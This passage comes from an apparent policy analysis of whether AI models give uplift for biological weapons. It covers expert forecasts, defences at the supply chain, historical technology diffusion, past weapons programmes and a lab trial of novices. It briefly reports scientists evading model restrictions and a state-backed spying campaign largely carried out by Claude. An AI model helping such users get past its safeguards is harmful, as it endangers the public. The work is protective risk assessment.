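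Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, told The New York Times (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*) that the five cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. Anthropic did not present them as evidence of an imminent threat. When it examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The five cases show that well-equipped scientists want these models enough to evade restrictions, but because Anthropic selected them as notable, they cannot show what proportion of dangerous users have laboratories. Anthropic also says it can no longer rule out that its current models would meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research,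 although it could rule this out for its 2025 models.

### From a learnable skill to a finished task

Even if every skill in SecureBio's table were easy to learn, an attacker would still have to combine them, obtain the materials, and keep a long project going without discovery. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that coordinating all of this over time is itself very difficult, and that one missing skill or an inadequate supply can disrupt the rest. Olvera gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with an estimated $1 billion and a staff that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. It sprayed what it believed was a biological weapon from a rooftop and harmed nobody, because it had made mistakes at several stages.

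Moulange replies that an AI model could help with some of the mistakes such groups are publicly known to have made. A model that advises on every stage might correct several of them at once, but this is an open question. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* finds that models now give large uplift at the ideas stage and substantial uplift in design. It also finds that uplift across the full chain is low and uncertain, and has not risen steadily from one model to the next.

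The critics' position is also weaker about the future than about the present. Olvera says that none of the difficulties she describes is permanent, and that even the most sceptical experts she interviewed expected general-purpose laboratory robots to make expertise easier to transfer eventually. AI can also reduce the amount of laboratory work a project needs. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, gives the example of designing proteins that attach to a chosen target. In 2022 about one design in a thousand worked, and by 2025 about half did, so better software has replaced most of the laboratory work at that step.

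Kaelber, who uses AI in biological engineering, expects the team and budget needed to alter a virus to keep shrinking. He thinks AI tools already let moderately skilled people do design work that used to require experts. But he thinks these tools cannot invent a wholly new virus, and that nobody can manufacture one without access to vital parts of the biological supply chain.

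## The view that defences belong at the complements

If nobody can make a virus without certain parts of the biological supply chain, as Kaelber believes, then governments can guard those parts whatever happens to AI models. A third group of researchers builds a general policy on this idea. They expect dangerous capabilities to become available to almost anyone eventually, and they want governments and companies to use the period before then to make materials harder to get, computer systems harder to break into and epidemics easier to contain. They treat a worrying result in a capability evaluation chiefly as a warning that this period has begun.

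Both sides of the dispute about tacit knowledge have a reason to support this policy, either to preserve complements they think hold harm back or to repair ones they think are weakening. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, also prefer resilience to restrictions on models.

### Buying time before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued against a strategy proposed by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They wanted to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, protecting model files from theft and building safeguards into the models. Toner accepted most of their premises. She agreed that AI could make it much easier to carry out attacks that kill thousands or millions, that some people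 would try, and that society is not ready. But she thought a serious attempt to keep such models from spreading would threaten freedom and still fail.

Her argument rests on the difference between aiming a policy at the frontier, meaning the best models at any given time, and aiming it at a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. The frontier gets more expensive to reach every year, so few organisations can get there and governments can watch them. The cost of reaching a fixed level falls quickly once someone has reached it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020 by one estimate. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. If costs kept falling at that rate, a capability that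 cost $100 million to train would cost $1 million four years later.

Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land.

Toner calls the available time an *adaptation buffer*. It begins when people can clearly forecast that a capability is coming and ends when the capability is widely available. Governments and companies can delay the end by keeping new frontier models private for a while, which she supports as a limited measure. They can also make the buffer start earlier by forecasting better, so she values trials that test how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks.

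She thought the buffer for models that help novices create known pathogens had already begun, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help of this kind. That may have been premature, given the result of the beginners' trial in mid-2025. But acting too early does less harm under her policy than under a policy of restriction. Her suggestions for biology include disease monitoring, stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines that work against many strains, all of which would also be useful in a natural epidemic.

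### Avoiding, defending and remedying

Bernardi and colleagues describe a chain of five stages that helps sort such measures: a company develops a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Most AI safety work acts on the first two stages. Adaptation means taking those two as given and acting on the other three.

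| Kind of measure | What it reduces | Example for a phishing email | Example for an attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Dangerous use | Making staff names and contact details harder to find | International agreements to prosecute attackers |
| Defence | Initial harm from the use | Training staff to recognise the email | Finding and repairing software flaws with AI |
| Remedy | Wider effects of the harm | Keeping some false documents on the company's servers | Backup power for hospitals |

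Avoidance can work by making an action harder or by worsening the consequences for the person who takes it. Bernardi and colleagues connect these to what military strategists call deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment. Limiting access to the resources an action requires is the only part of the scheme that directly targets an attacker's complements. Synthesis screening, for instance, is a form of avoidance that makes materials harder to get. Stockpiled masks limit an epidemic that has already begun, but don't affect the attacker's resources.

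The effects of the three kinds of measure also multiply. Suppose an AI model makes successful attacks five times as likely, but avoidance halves the number of attempts, defence halves the chance that an attempt succeeds, and remedies halve the damage from each success. Expected harm would then be five eighths of what it was before the model existed, whereas any one of these measures alone would leave it at two and a half times that level. The calculation assumes that the measures do not interfere with one another and attackers do not adapt.

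### What forecasters expected from safeguards

The most direct attempt to estimate the value of such defences is *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025 (an LLM is a large language model). It surveyed 46 experts, including faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at think tanks. Twenty-seven reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% of the 46 had doctorates. It also surveyed 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, and how that chance would change under thirteen assumptions about what AI could do.

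The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, or about once in 330 years. The estimate rose to 1.5% assuming AI matched the best team of experts on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Superforecasters gave similar answers.

Participants then considered a world in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a living virus in a laboratory. The experts' median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% when they also assumed that frontier models were closed and protected against users who try to defeat their safeguards, and that major economies required DNA suppliers to check both customers and orders. Together, these measures removed about nine tenths of the added risk.

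That result only partly supports defences at the complements, because one of the two measures, keeping models closed, acts on the model. The 0.4% figure does not separate the effect of screening from that of keeping models closed, and Toner's argument implies that models of any given capability will not stay closed for long. If they became open, screening would be the only one of the two measures left.

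The experts were also wrong about timing. Most expected AI to match the best virology team only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Their answers imply a yearly risk of about 1.5% once AI reached that level.

A later survey by the same institute suggests otherwise. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters for estimates before and after they learned the results of the beginners' trial. The question was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The median starting estimate was again 0.3%. Of the 65 forecasters who answered a second time, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them.

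| Survey | Assumption | Median yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 study, experts | None | 0.3% |
| 2025 study, experts | AI matches the best virology team on the test | 1.5% |
| 2025 study, experts | AI enables half of non-experts to make a virus | 1.25% |
| 2025 study, experts | The same, with closed and protected models and DNA screening | 0.4% |
| Later survey | None, before the trial results | 0.3% |
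| Later survey | None, after the trial results | 0.2% |
| Later survey | A new trial in which 25% succeed with AI and 5% without | 0.7% |
| Later survey | A new trial in which 50% succeed | 1.3% |

Different people answered the two surveys, so the unchanged starting figure does not prove that the 1.5% was too high. But the informed group asked after AI had passed the virology test gave a risk no higher than another informed group had given before AI passed it. Individual estimates also varied widely. In the later survey, the middle half of the first answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, though this range narrowed after forecasters saw the trial results and one another's estimates.

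Forecasters expected AI to pass written tests later than it did and to help beginners in the laboratory more than it did. Their median prediction was that 27% of beginners with access to a model would finish the core tasks, about five times the true share. Anyone who wants an evaluation to mark the start of a buffer has to decide which of the two kinds of result counts.

### RAND's nine defences

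In August 2026 RAND published a strategy of nine overlapping defences against AI-assisted biological attacks. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), the defences fall into four classes, which are managing access to information, including biological software and data that could help an attacker; disrupting access to materials; looking for early signs of misuse; and deterring people from trying. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) explains that the strategy covers only disasters at least about ten times as large as the COVID-19 pandemic and concentrates on preventing a release.

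RAND's analysts sorted possible attackers into six profiles, from a poorly equipped individual or small group to a state whose AI and biology capabilities nearly match America's. They found that attackers who are easier to stop are often harder to deter. A lone person with little training has to get information and materials from others, who can refuse, but threats may mean little to someone driven by ideology. A state can do most of the work in its own institutions, so outsiders can seldom block it, but it has more to lose if others find out.

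This helps explain why RAND counts public health preparedness as deterrence. A government that expects an epidemic to be contained quickly has less reason to start one. The same expectation might not discourage someone who would be satisfied with causing any amount of harm, though preparedness would still save lives.

A group that has as much money as a state but is as indifferent to punishment as a lone fanatic is a hard case for this view. Aum Shinrikyo had at least the money, and if a model corrected mistakes like those that spoiled its attack, defences outside the model would have to do more to stop such a group. RAND proposes pooling warning signs from AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies, because the combined records may reveal a pattern that each organisation alone would dismiss.

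### Whether anyone will build the defences in time

Suppliers, universities, banks, cloud companies, hospitals and public health agencies each look after some of the complements, and no single body controls them all. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 22 participants drew up plans for reducing risk at different points. The plans ranged from technical fixes to changes in policy and organisation, and the participants had to work out who would be responsible for what and how the plans depended on other conditions. Responsibility is scattered even within the United States government. A report carried by The Republic of Agora (2026), for example, proposes a lead role for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in disease data, a new unit for biological threats in the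 intelligence services, and a biosafety and biosecurity office in the Department of Commerce.

Toner sees some advantage in having so many owners, because cities, companies and individuals can start work without waiting for a treaty. This is true of a hospital repairing its own network, but less so of controls on materials traded across borders. RAND's analysts concede that several of their defences would be weaker if the United States acted alone.

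Governments have also been slow to pay for defences. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that work to widen DNA screening is at an early stage and could quickly fall behind. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, report that international efforts to write guidelines against the misuse of biotechnology suffer from inadequate funding and weak enforcement. Bernardi and colleagues note that it took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

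The forecasts at least give a reason to spend more. If the two safeguards in the Forecasting Research Institute's study lowered the yearly risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, they would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year, since each epidemic in the study kills more than 100,000 people. Some measures also need little invention. RAND's *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) lists enforcing the existing protections for materials and equipment among its priorities.

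A harder problem is that most people who use these complements are doing ordinary science. The Belfer Center at Harvard traces the danger to a combination of AI models, biological data and manufacturing, each useful by itself. Steph Guerra, the lead author of RAND's strategy, told Axios that open biological data exist "for discovery and saving lives", and proposed tiered access, which would limit the most easily misused data to legitimate scientists. This would change current practice considerably. One analysis that Chan and colleagues cite found that 61.5% of the biological AI tools it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source, and that a tool's openness was unrelated to how easily people could misuse it.

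Tiered access would do little against insiders, who already have permission. Chan and colleagues consider insiders a distinct risk for this reason, and the scientists in Anthropic's five cases might have passed many checks on their qualifications. Controls on materials are best suited to the lone outsider, whom synthesis screening and model safeguards also have the best chance of stopping.

Time may be the most serious problem. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, while RAND's hardest defences take more than four years to build. With a good forecast, defenders could start preparing well before a frontier model has the capability, but the experts' forecasts for the virology test were more than four years too late. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, add that AI assistance could improve at the pace of software, while physical defences cannot. *Asymmetries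 in Biosecurity*, a summary of another RAND study, argues that biology already favours the attacker and the defenders' one advantage, better access to tools and knowledge, could erode.

Toner acknowledges that her strategy may fail because the buffer is too short or the changes are too difficult, and that several new threats arriving within a few years could overwhelm it. She still thinks that using whatever time there is would achieve more than trying to permanently stop models from spreading.

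A few months' delay helps most where defenders can act quickly. A company that withholds a model able to find software flaws, as Anthropic did with Mythos, gives others a chance to repair those flaws first. In biology, a few months might be enough to enforce existing rules or enlarge a stockpile, but not to build slower defences. Work on those would have to start before any evaluation found a danger. Guerra (2026) makes that argument in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, calling for layered defences before AI-enabled weapons become "undeniably advanced". Governments would also need to know how quickly capabilities are spreading. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, an account of crisis exercises at RAND, recommend that the United States monitor this directly.

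## How long earlier technologies waited for their complements

Toner's adaptation buffer is useful only if it lasts long enough for defenders to act, and its length depends partly on how quickly people assemble the other things a capability needs. The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known historical example in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), where he tried to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by then. He argued that electric motors took about forty years to make American factories much more productive, because so much else had to change first. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of electric power refers to the same history.

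### Electric motors in steam-age factories

A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine, which turned metal shafts along the ceiling of every floor. Leather belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. Devine (1983) explains in *From Shafts to Wires* that the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, the shafts turned all day even when few machines were working, and one breakdown could stop the entire plant.

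Electric motors probably first drove factory machines in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power. At first, most owners put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. This let a textile mill draw power from a river some distance away, but work on the factory floor stayed the same. By the late 1890s, manufacturers were starting to give each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. The last step, called unit drive, gave every machine its own motor.

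Much of the benefit of unit drive came from removing the shafts. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes how walls no longer had to support heavy overhead equipment, so factories could be light, single-storey buildings. Managers could also arrange machines in the order the work passed through them and alter one department without shutting down the others.

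Owners were slow to make these changes mainly because their old factories, designed for shafts, still made money, and replacing them early would not have paid. Electricity also had to become cheap, which happened after about 1914, when regional power companies cut their prices in real terms and more factories could buy power instead of generating it. These companies could grow to serve whole regions only after political changes freed them from regulation by individual towns.

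The workforce changed as well. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and new laws restricted it afterwards. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier. Employers hired more selectively, and workers changed jobs less often. This suited electrified factories, where disruption was expensive and each worker had more room to specialise and use their own judgement.

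In 1900, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery. Their share passed half by 1919 and was nearly 80% in 1929. For about three decades before 1919, manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it. Over the next ten years the gap was more than 5% a year, and it widened in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

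David and Wright warn against explaining the surge by technology alone. The change in the labour market was largely independent of electricity, and the 1920s were also a good time to invest in new buildings. The forty-year wait therefore reflects particular conditions in one country, and cheaper power or scarcer labour might have shortened it.

It is also the time until a whole industry benefited, which is much longer than the time until somebody found a use for a motor. Some owners used motors without waiting for the single-storey factory. By 1889 American factories had more than 15,000 horsepower of electric motors, over a quarter of it in printing and publishing, where steady speed and cleanliness mattered.

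### How long technologies take to reach a country

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2008) looked for a general pattern across 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Their *adoption lag* is the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country. Records seldom give the date of adoption, so Comin and Hobijn inferred it from how use grew. Use tends to rise steeply soon after adoption and more slowly later, so a steep curve suggests recent adoption.

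For steam and motor ships, dated from a 1788 patent, this method gives adoption dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. Across all the technologies, the average lag was 47 years and the median was 35. The published version, Comin and Hobijn (2010), puts the average at 45. The lag was about 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented, and this trend was almost the same before and after 1950.

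These averages leave out about a third of the country-technology pairs, because the method gave implausible or imprecise dates for them. Some countries' records began too late to show the early growth, and in others war or decolonisation had disrupted it.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization, have since extended the method to mobile networks and green energy. Their paper, *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, covers 31 technologies and 139 countries and finds an average lag of 41 years. The table shows some of their estimates. The fastest tenth of countries had lags shorter than the figure in the last column.

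| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years | Fastest tenth of countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 | 32 |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 | 17 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 19 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 12 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 39 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 36 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 11 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 11 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 1 |
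| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | About 0 |

Fink and colleagues date electric cars, personal computers and mobile phones to the same year, but electric cars took more than twice as long as the other two to reach the average country. They suggest that infrastructure, the ease of expanding production and government support may explain why green technologies have spread at different speeds. A technology's complements may therefore matter more than its age. By that reasoning, an AI capability that needs only a computer should spread at the speed of the internet, while one that needs specialised facilities or equipment may take much longer.

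The shortest lags are partly a product of the method, because nobody can yet observe a forty-year lag for a technology invented in 2009. The 4G figure also counts everyone within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. But the method does not explain the steady fall in lags among older inventions, which have had time to reach slow countries.

### Money and organisation in military innovation

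Armed forces resemble attackers more closely than firms do, because they adopt technology to do damage. Horowitz (2010) argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that a state or group can adopt a new way of fighting only if it has enough money to buy or build the technology and can change how it recruits, trains and operates. He calls this adoption-capacity theory.

A review in Strategic Studies Quarterly summarises Horowitz's cases. Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and reorganisation. After the Second World War, carrier technology spread further than the ability to fight with it, and most countries preferred to counter carriers with submarines and missiles. Nuclear weapons require a lot of money but much less reorganisation, since even a crude one is immensely powerful. He expected this cost to fall as information spread and more scientists gained experience.

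Suicide bombing costs little, but the group loses members and their expertise, and an established group may have to change a good deal to use it. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, both old and successful, did not adopt it, but al-Qaeda did. Past success can also hold a navy back. When Britain's new dreadnought battleships made older fleets obsolete, Germany was able to catch up partly because it had less of an old fleet to replace, much as a firm building its first factory in the 1920s had no old plant to scrap.

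In *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, Gilli and Gilli (2015) question the evidence on suicide bombing. Horowitz compared 233 terrorist groups and found that older ones, which he assumed were more rigid, were less likely to adopt the tactic. But he calculated each group's age by subtracting its founding year from 2006, even if the group no longer existed. A group that lasted one year would count as 23 years old if it was founded in 1983, but one year old if it was founded in 2005. Of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing, 18 formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the tactic was already notorious.

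Gilli and Gilli accept that organisation affects the spread of military innovations in general, and found that it slowed the spread of drones. More broadly, they object that Horowitz treated every group that did not adopt suicide bombing as unable to adopt it. When they added a rough measure of each group's incentive to use suicide bombing, the effect of organisation was no longer statistically significant in seven of nine analyses.

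The same objection applies to arguments based on the rarity of biological attacks. Few groups are known to have tried, and the rest may have lacked either the ability or the wish. An AI model that supplied the ability could lead to many more attacks if that was what they lacked, but it might change little if they lacked the wish.

Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) applies similar reasoning to whole economies. It argues that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology across many industries rather than by dominating a few new ones (summarised in Wellisz, *Tomorrow's Electricity*, 2024). Japan led in computer hardware and consumer electronics in the 1980s, but Ding argues that the United States gained more because it had many more software engineers and computer scientists to put computers to use (summarised in Foundation for American Innovation,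 *From Laboratory to Hegemony*). He calls such a supply of trained people *skill infrastructure*. He thinks the United States is better placed than China to develop it for AI, though he acknowledges that technological forecasts are speculative (*Asia Policy* roundtable, 2025).

Ding's theory concerns growth over decades, so it cannot predict what a small group will do with a new model. But it does suggest that when a country widely teaches the skills its firms need to use AI, attackers will also find those skills more easily.

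### Weapons programmes with ample resources

The closest precedents are programmes to build weapons that require scarce expertise. Three studies examine why some struggled despite generous resources. The figures below are rounded, and those for secret programmes are uncertain.

| Programme | Money | People | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| American atomic bomb | About $2 billion at the time | About 130,000 at the peak | About 3 years to the first test |
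| American biological weapons | About $700 million | A few thousand at the peak | About 27 years |
| Soviet biological weapons | Billions of dollars | Tens of thousands at the peak | More than 60 years |
| Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme | A share of the cult's estimated $1 billion | A small team | About 5 years |

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi drew on interviews with American weapons designers. They concluded that designers relied on judgement they had learned from colleagues and test results and could not fully write down. If a generation stopped designing and testing weapons, some of that judgement would be lost, and a later generation would have to reinvent it. They argued that a society could "uninvent" nuclear weapons in this limited sense.

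They also noted that the countries that followed the United States did not build a bomb faster. Soviet spies obtained detailed information about the American bomb, but the first Soviet test still came four years after the first American one. British scientists had worked on the American project, yet Britain took more than five years to go from its January 1947 decision to build a bomb to its first test in October 1952.

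These delays are consistent with tacit knowledge being important, but they cannot measure how important it was. Both countries also had to build an industry to produce the nuclear material, and neither had as much money as the United States. The lack of industry or money, rather than know-how, could account for much of the delay.

For biological weapons, the fullest comparison is Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). The United States and the Soviet Union both produced weapons, but she argues that their programmes achieved far less than their budgets and staff would suggest. She attributes much of the gap to management. Scientists made the most progress where they stayed in one place for years and could talk freely to people in other specialities and at other stages of the work.

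In the Soviet Union, the authorities kept the work secret by dividing it among separate institutes and limiting what each knew about the others. This made it hard for teams to learn from each other's mistakes. One weapon, for example, took five years to reproduce at a second Soviet site. More money could pay for another institute, but its staff still had to learn what their colleagues elsewhere already knew.

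Aum Shinrikyo is the main non-state case. Richard Danzig and colleagues studied the group for the Center for a New American Security, partly by interviewing former members in prison. *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) judges the biological programme a failure and the chemical programme more capable than its attacks showed, even though one of those attacks killed thirteen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

The two programmes shared leaders, funds and a need for secrecy, so money and general organisation cannot explain why only one failed. The difference probably came from the work itself and the people assigned to it, which supports Olvera's warning that success with chemistry may not carry over to living things.

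Danzig and colleagues found that the cult's rigid hierarchy let leaders start and fund a weapons programme without persuading anyone, but also distorted how the cult developed its weapons and judged its results. Members kept going after repeated accidents and failures, and the police left them alone for years. The study compares such groups to a game of Russian roulette, in which several harmless turns are little guide to whether the next will be harmless. Closer police attention might have given a similar group less time to fail, while more honest internal criticism might have reduced the time it needed to succeed.

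### What carries over to attackers

Some causes of delay in these cases hardly apply to an attacker. A firm adopts a technology to make a profit, so it has to reorganise until the technology works reliably and pays for itself. Someone planning a single attack has no old equipment to write off and, as Kapoor and Narayanan concede, does not have to go through slow organisational adoption.

Reliability also matters less for an attacker. A factory process that worked one time in twenty would be useless, but an attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success.

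The averages in adoption studies are also the wrong statistic for judging misuse, because they describe typical countries, while harm can come from a few unusually early or capable users. Electricity took 49 years to reach the average country but 19 years or less to reach the fastest tenth of countries, and a few factories were using electric motors almost as soon as anyone sold power.

Other causes of delay do apply to attackers. Like factory owners, they may have to wait until somebody sells a missing input cheaply. Ransomware, for example, became much more profitable once criminals could conveniently collect payment in cryptocurrency. Attackers who work in a group still have to learn from one another and hold the team together, and secrecy makes both harder.

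It is harder to say how much confidence the weapons cases deserve, because there are so few of them. Suppose historians knew of five comparable groups and all five had failed. If each had the same independent chance of success, that chance could be as high as 45% and all five would still fail one time in twenty. The actual cases also differ too much in aims, period and resources to count as repeated trials of the same thing.

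The known programmes are also not a random selection. Historians can study a secret programme if a defector describes it, a government releases its files or an attack exposes it. Groups that gave up early leave little trace, which makes failure look rarer than it was, while a state that succeeded and kept quiet would make success look rarer. Russia has never fully opened the Soviet records, and Danzig and colleagues had to rely partly on prisoners' memories. These gaps bias the record in different directions, so simply raising or lowering the estimated danger would not correct for them.

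### How quickly people have taken up AI

Generative AI has spread quickly by these standards, though at first people used it for little of their work. Narayanan's slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay report that in 2024, less than two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, about 40% of American adults were already using generative AI, but workers used it in only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours. He put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people got about a quarter more done in the hours when they used it.

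Those figures are too old to describe use in 2026, because the models and the ways people work with them have changed a great deal. But they do show that the number of users can grow much faster than the amount of work they do with a technology. Fink and colleagues similarly distinguish when a country adopts a technology from how intensively it uses it. Across the 31 technologies they studied, developing economies used what they had adopted only 53% as intensively as advanced economies did.

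If the trend across all their technologies continued, something invented in 2022, the year of ChatGPT's release, would take roughly eight years to reach a typical country. The trend for inventions since 1990 gives about a year and a half, but it rests on only three technologies, all mobile networks. Either estimate for AI also depends on when AI counts as invented, since researchers built the first artificial neural networks in the 1950s.

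The electric motor may still be a good guide for economic growth, which depends most on how deeply a technology is used, but for misuse, wide access may be enough. The state-backed spying campaign in which Claude did most of the work became public three years after ChatGPT appeared. The attackers already had the money and organisation that Horowitz says an adopter needs, because a state backed them.

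## What uplift trials show about laboratory skill

Wide access to AI models raises the danger of biological misuse only if people can use a model's answers to do laboratory work. Uplift trials test whether they can, but researchers have to provide some of what an attacker would need to find alone, such as a workplace, materials or a precise statement of the goal. Each result therefore applies to someone who already has those things.

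### Eight weeks in a stocked laboratory

The research non-profit Active Site ran the trial of 153 beginners that most forecasters misjudged. It took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. About four fifths of the participants were undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, but half came from a biological science, so many already had some knowledge of the subject.

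All participants received safety training and four hours of instruction in using AI models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Each person could spend up to 156 hours in the laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions.

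The participants attempted five harmless tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus that cannot reproduce by itself, and measuring genetic material. The middle three, the core tasks, stand in for the main stages of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Active Site considers the virus it chose easier to make than influenza.

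The laboratory was fully equipped and already stocked with the materials. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick what they needed from an inventory that also listed irrelevant items. They could repeat a task as often as they liked, but they could not message anyone for help or study the tasks at home. Scientists judged whether each sample met the standard without knowing which group it came from.

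Four of the 77 people who could use AI models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who could not (6.6%). If models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the group with models would occur by chance about three times in four (P = 0.759).

On individual tasks, the group with models usually did somewhat better. In Active Site's figures, 69% of them succeeded at the cell task, against 55% of the internet group. They also did better at virus production (18% to 12%), measuring genetic material (10% to 7%) and handling liquids (82% to 78%), but worse at DNA assembly (16% to 18%). None of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. Among the 128 who attended nearly every session, the difference on the cell task was significant (80% to 63%). People with models also finished that task about six days sooner.

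The 55% is informative even without the comparison, because Hong and colleagues had expected far fewer beginners to grow cells alone. The work requires sterile technique and the ability to judge whether cells are healthy, which biologists traditionally learn from a mentor. The result fits SecureBio's argument that people can learn basic manual skills in weeks. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Videos are an inexpensive substitute for the demonstrations that Teece thought tacit knowledge requires.

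Success was also concentrated in a few people. Participants had to succeed at the cell task before attempting virus production, so anyone who completed both virus production and DNA assembly had completed all three core tasks. If success at those two had been unrelated, about 2% of the internet group and 3% of the model group would have completed all three. The actual share was about three times as high in the internet group and twice as high in the model group. An analyst who multiplied the separate success rates, as in the simplest risk chains, would have underestimated how many beginners could complete all three tasks.

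### What the trial was too small to see

Because so few people finished, one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. At that rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, to a rate of about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By a standard approximation, a trial would need more than 400 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting that doubling.

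Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to AI models would make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from a modest reduction in success to a large increase, but they put the probability of some benefit at about 85%. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32. They designed this analysis after the main results had proved uninformative, so it deserves less weight than one they had committed to in advance.

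They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that more people with models than without reached 21 of them. (Active Site's shorter summary counts 16 of 17.) This count overstates the strength of the evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so a small lead at the beginning of a task can show up at every later step.

Using the models more did not seem to help. Neither the amount of text people exchanged with them nor the number of pictures they uploaded predicted success with the cells, and 40% of the group never uploaded a picture. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models lowered their rating of how much the models had helped, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

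Unlike an attacker, participants in the trial did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Active Site also simplified some tasks, especially DNA assembly, and supplied the DNA for virus production, so participants did not have to use what they had made themselves. In these respects, the 5% and 7% overstate how many beginners could complete a whole project alone, but they may understate it because participants worked half days for eight weeks, and a determined person could continue for a year.

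The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed overestimated both groups, with median predictions of 12% for the internet group and 27% for the group with models. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%, while superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%. There were only 17 virologists, so their exact medians are uncertain, but people who learned these techniques long ago and among colleagues could easily overestimate beginners. Many risk models rely on expert estimates of what beginners can do, and this error is a reason to treat those estimates with caution.

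### Clumsy hands or bad advice

The low completion rate seemed to support the view that written help cannot replace practice. Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND have since reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) examines the DNA assembly task, the only one in which the group with models did worse.

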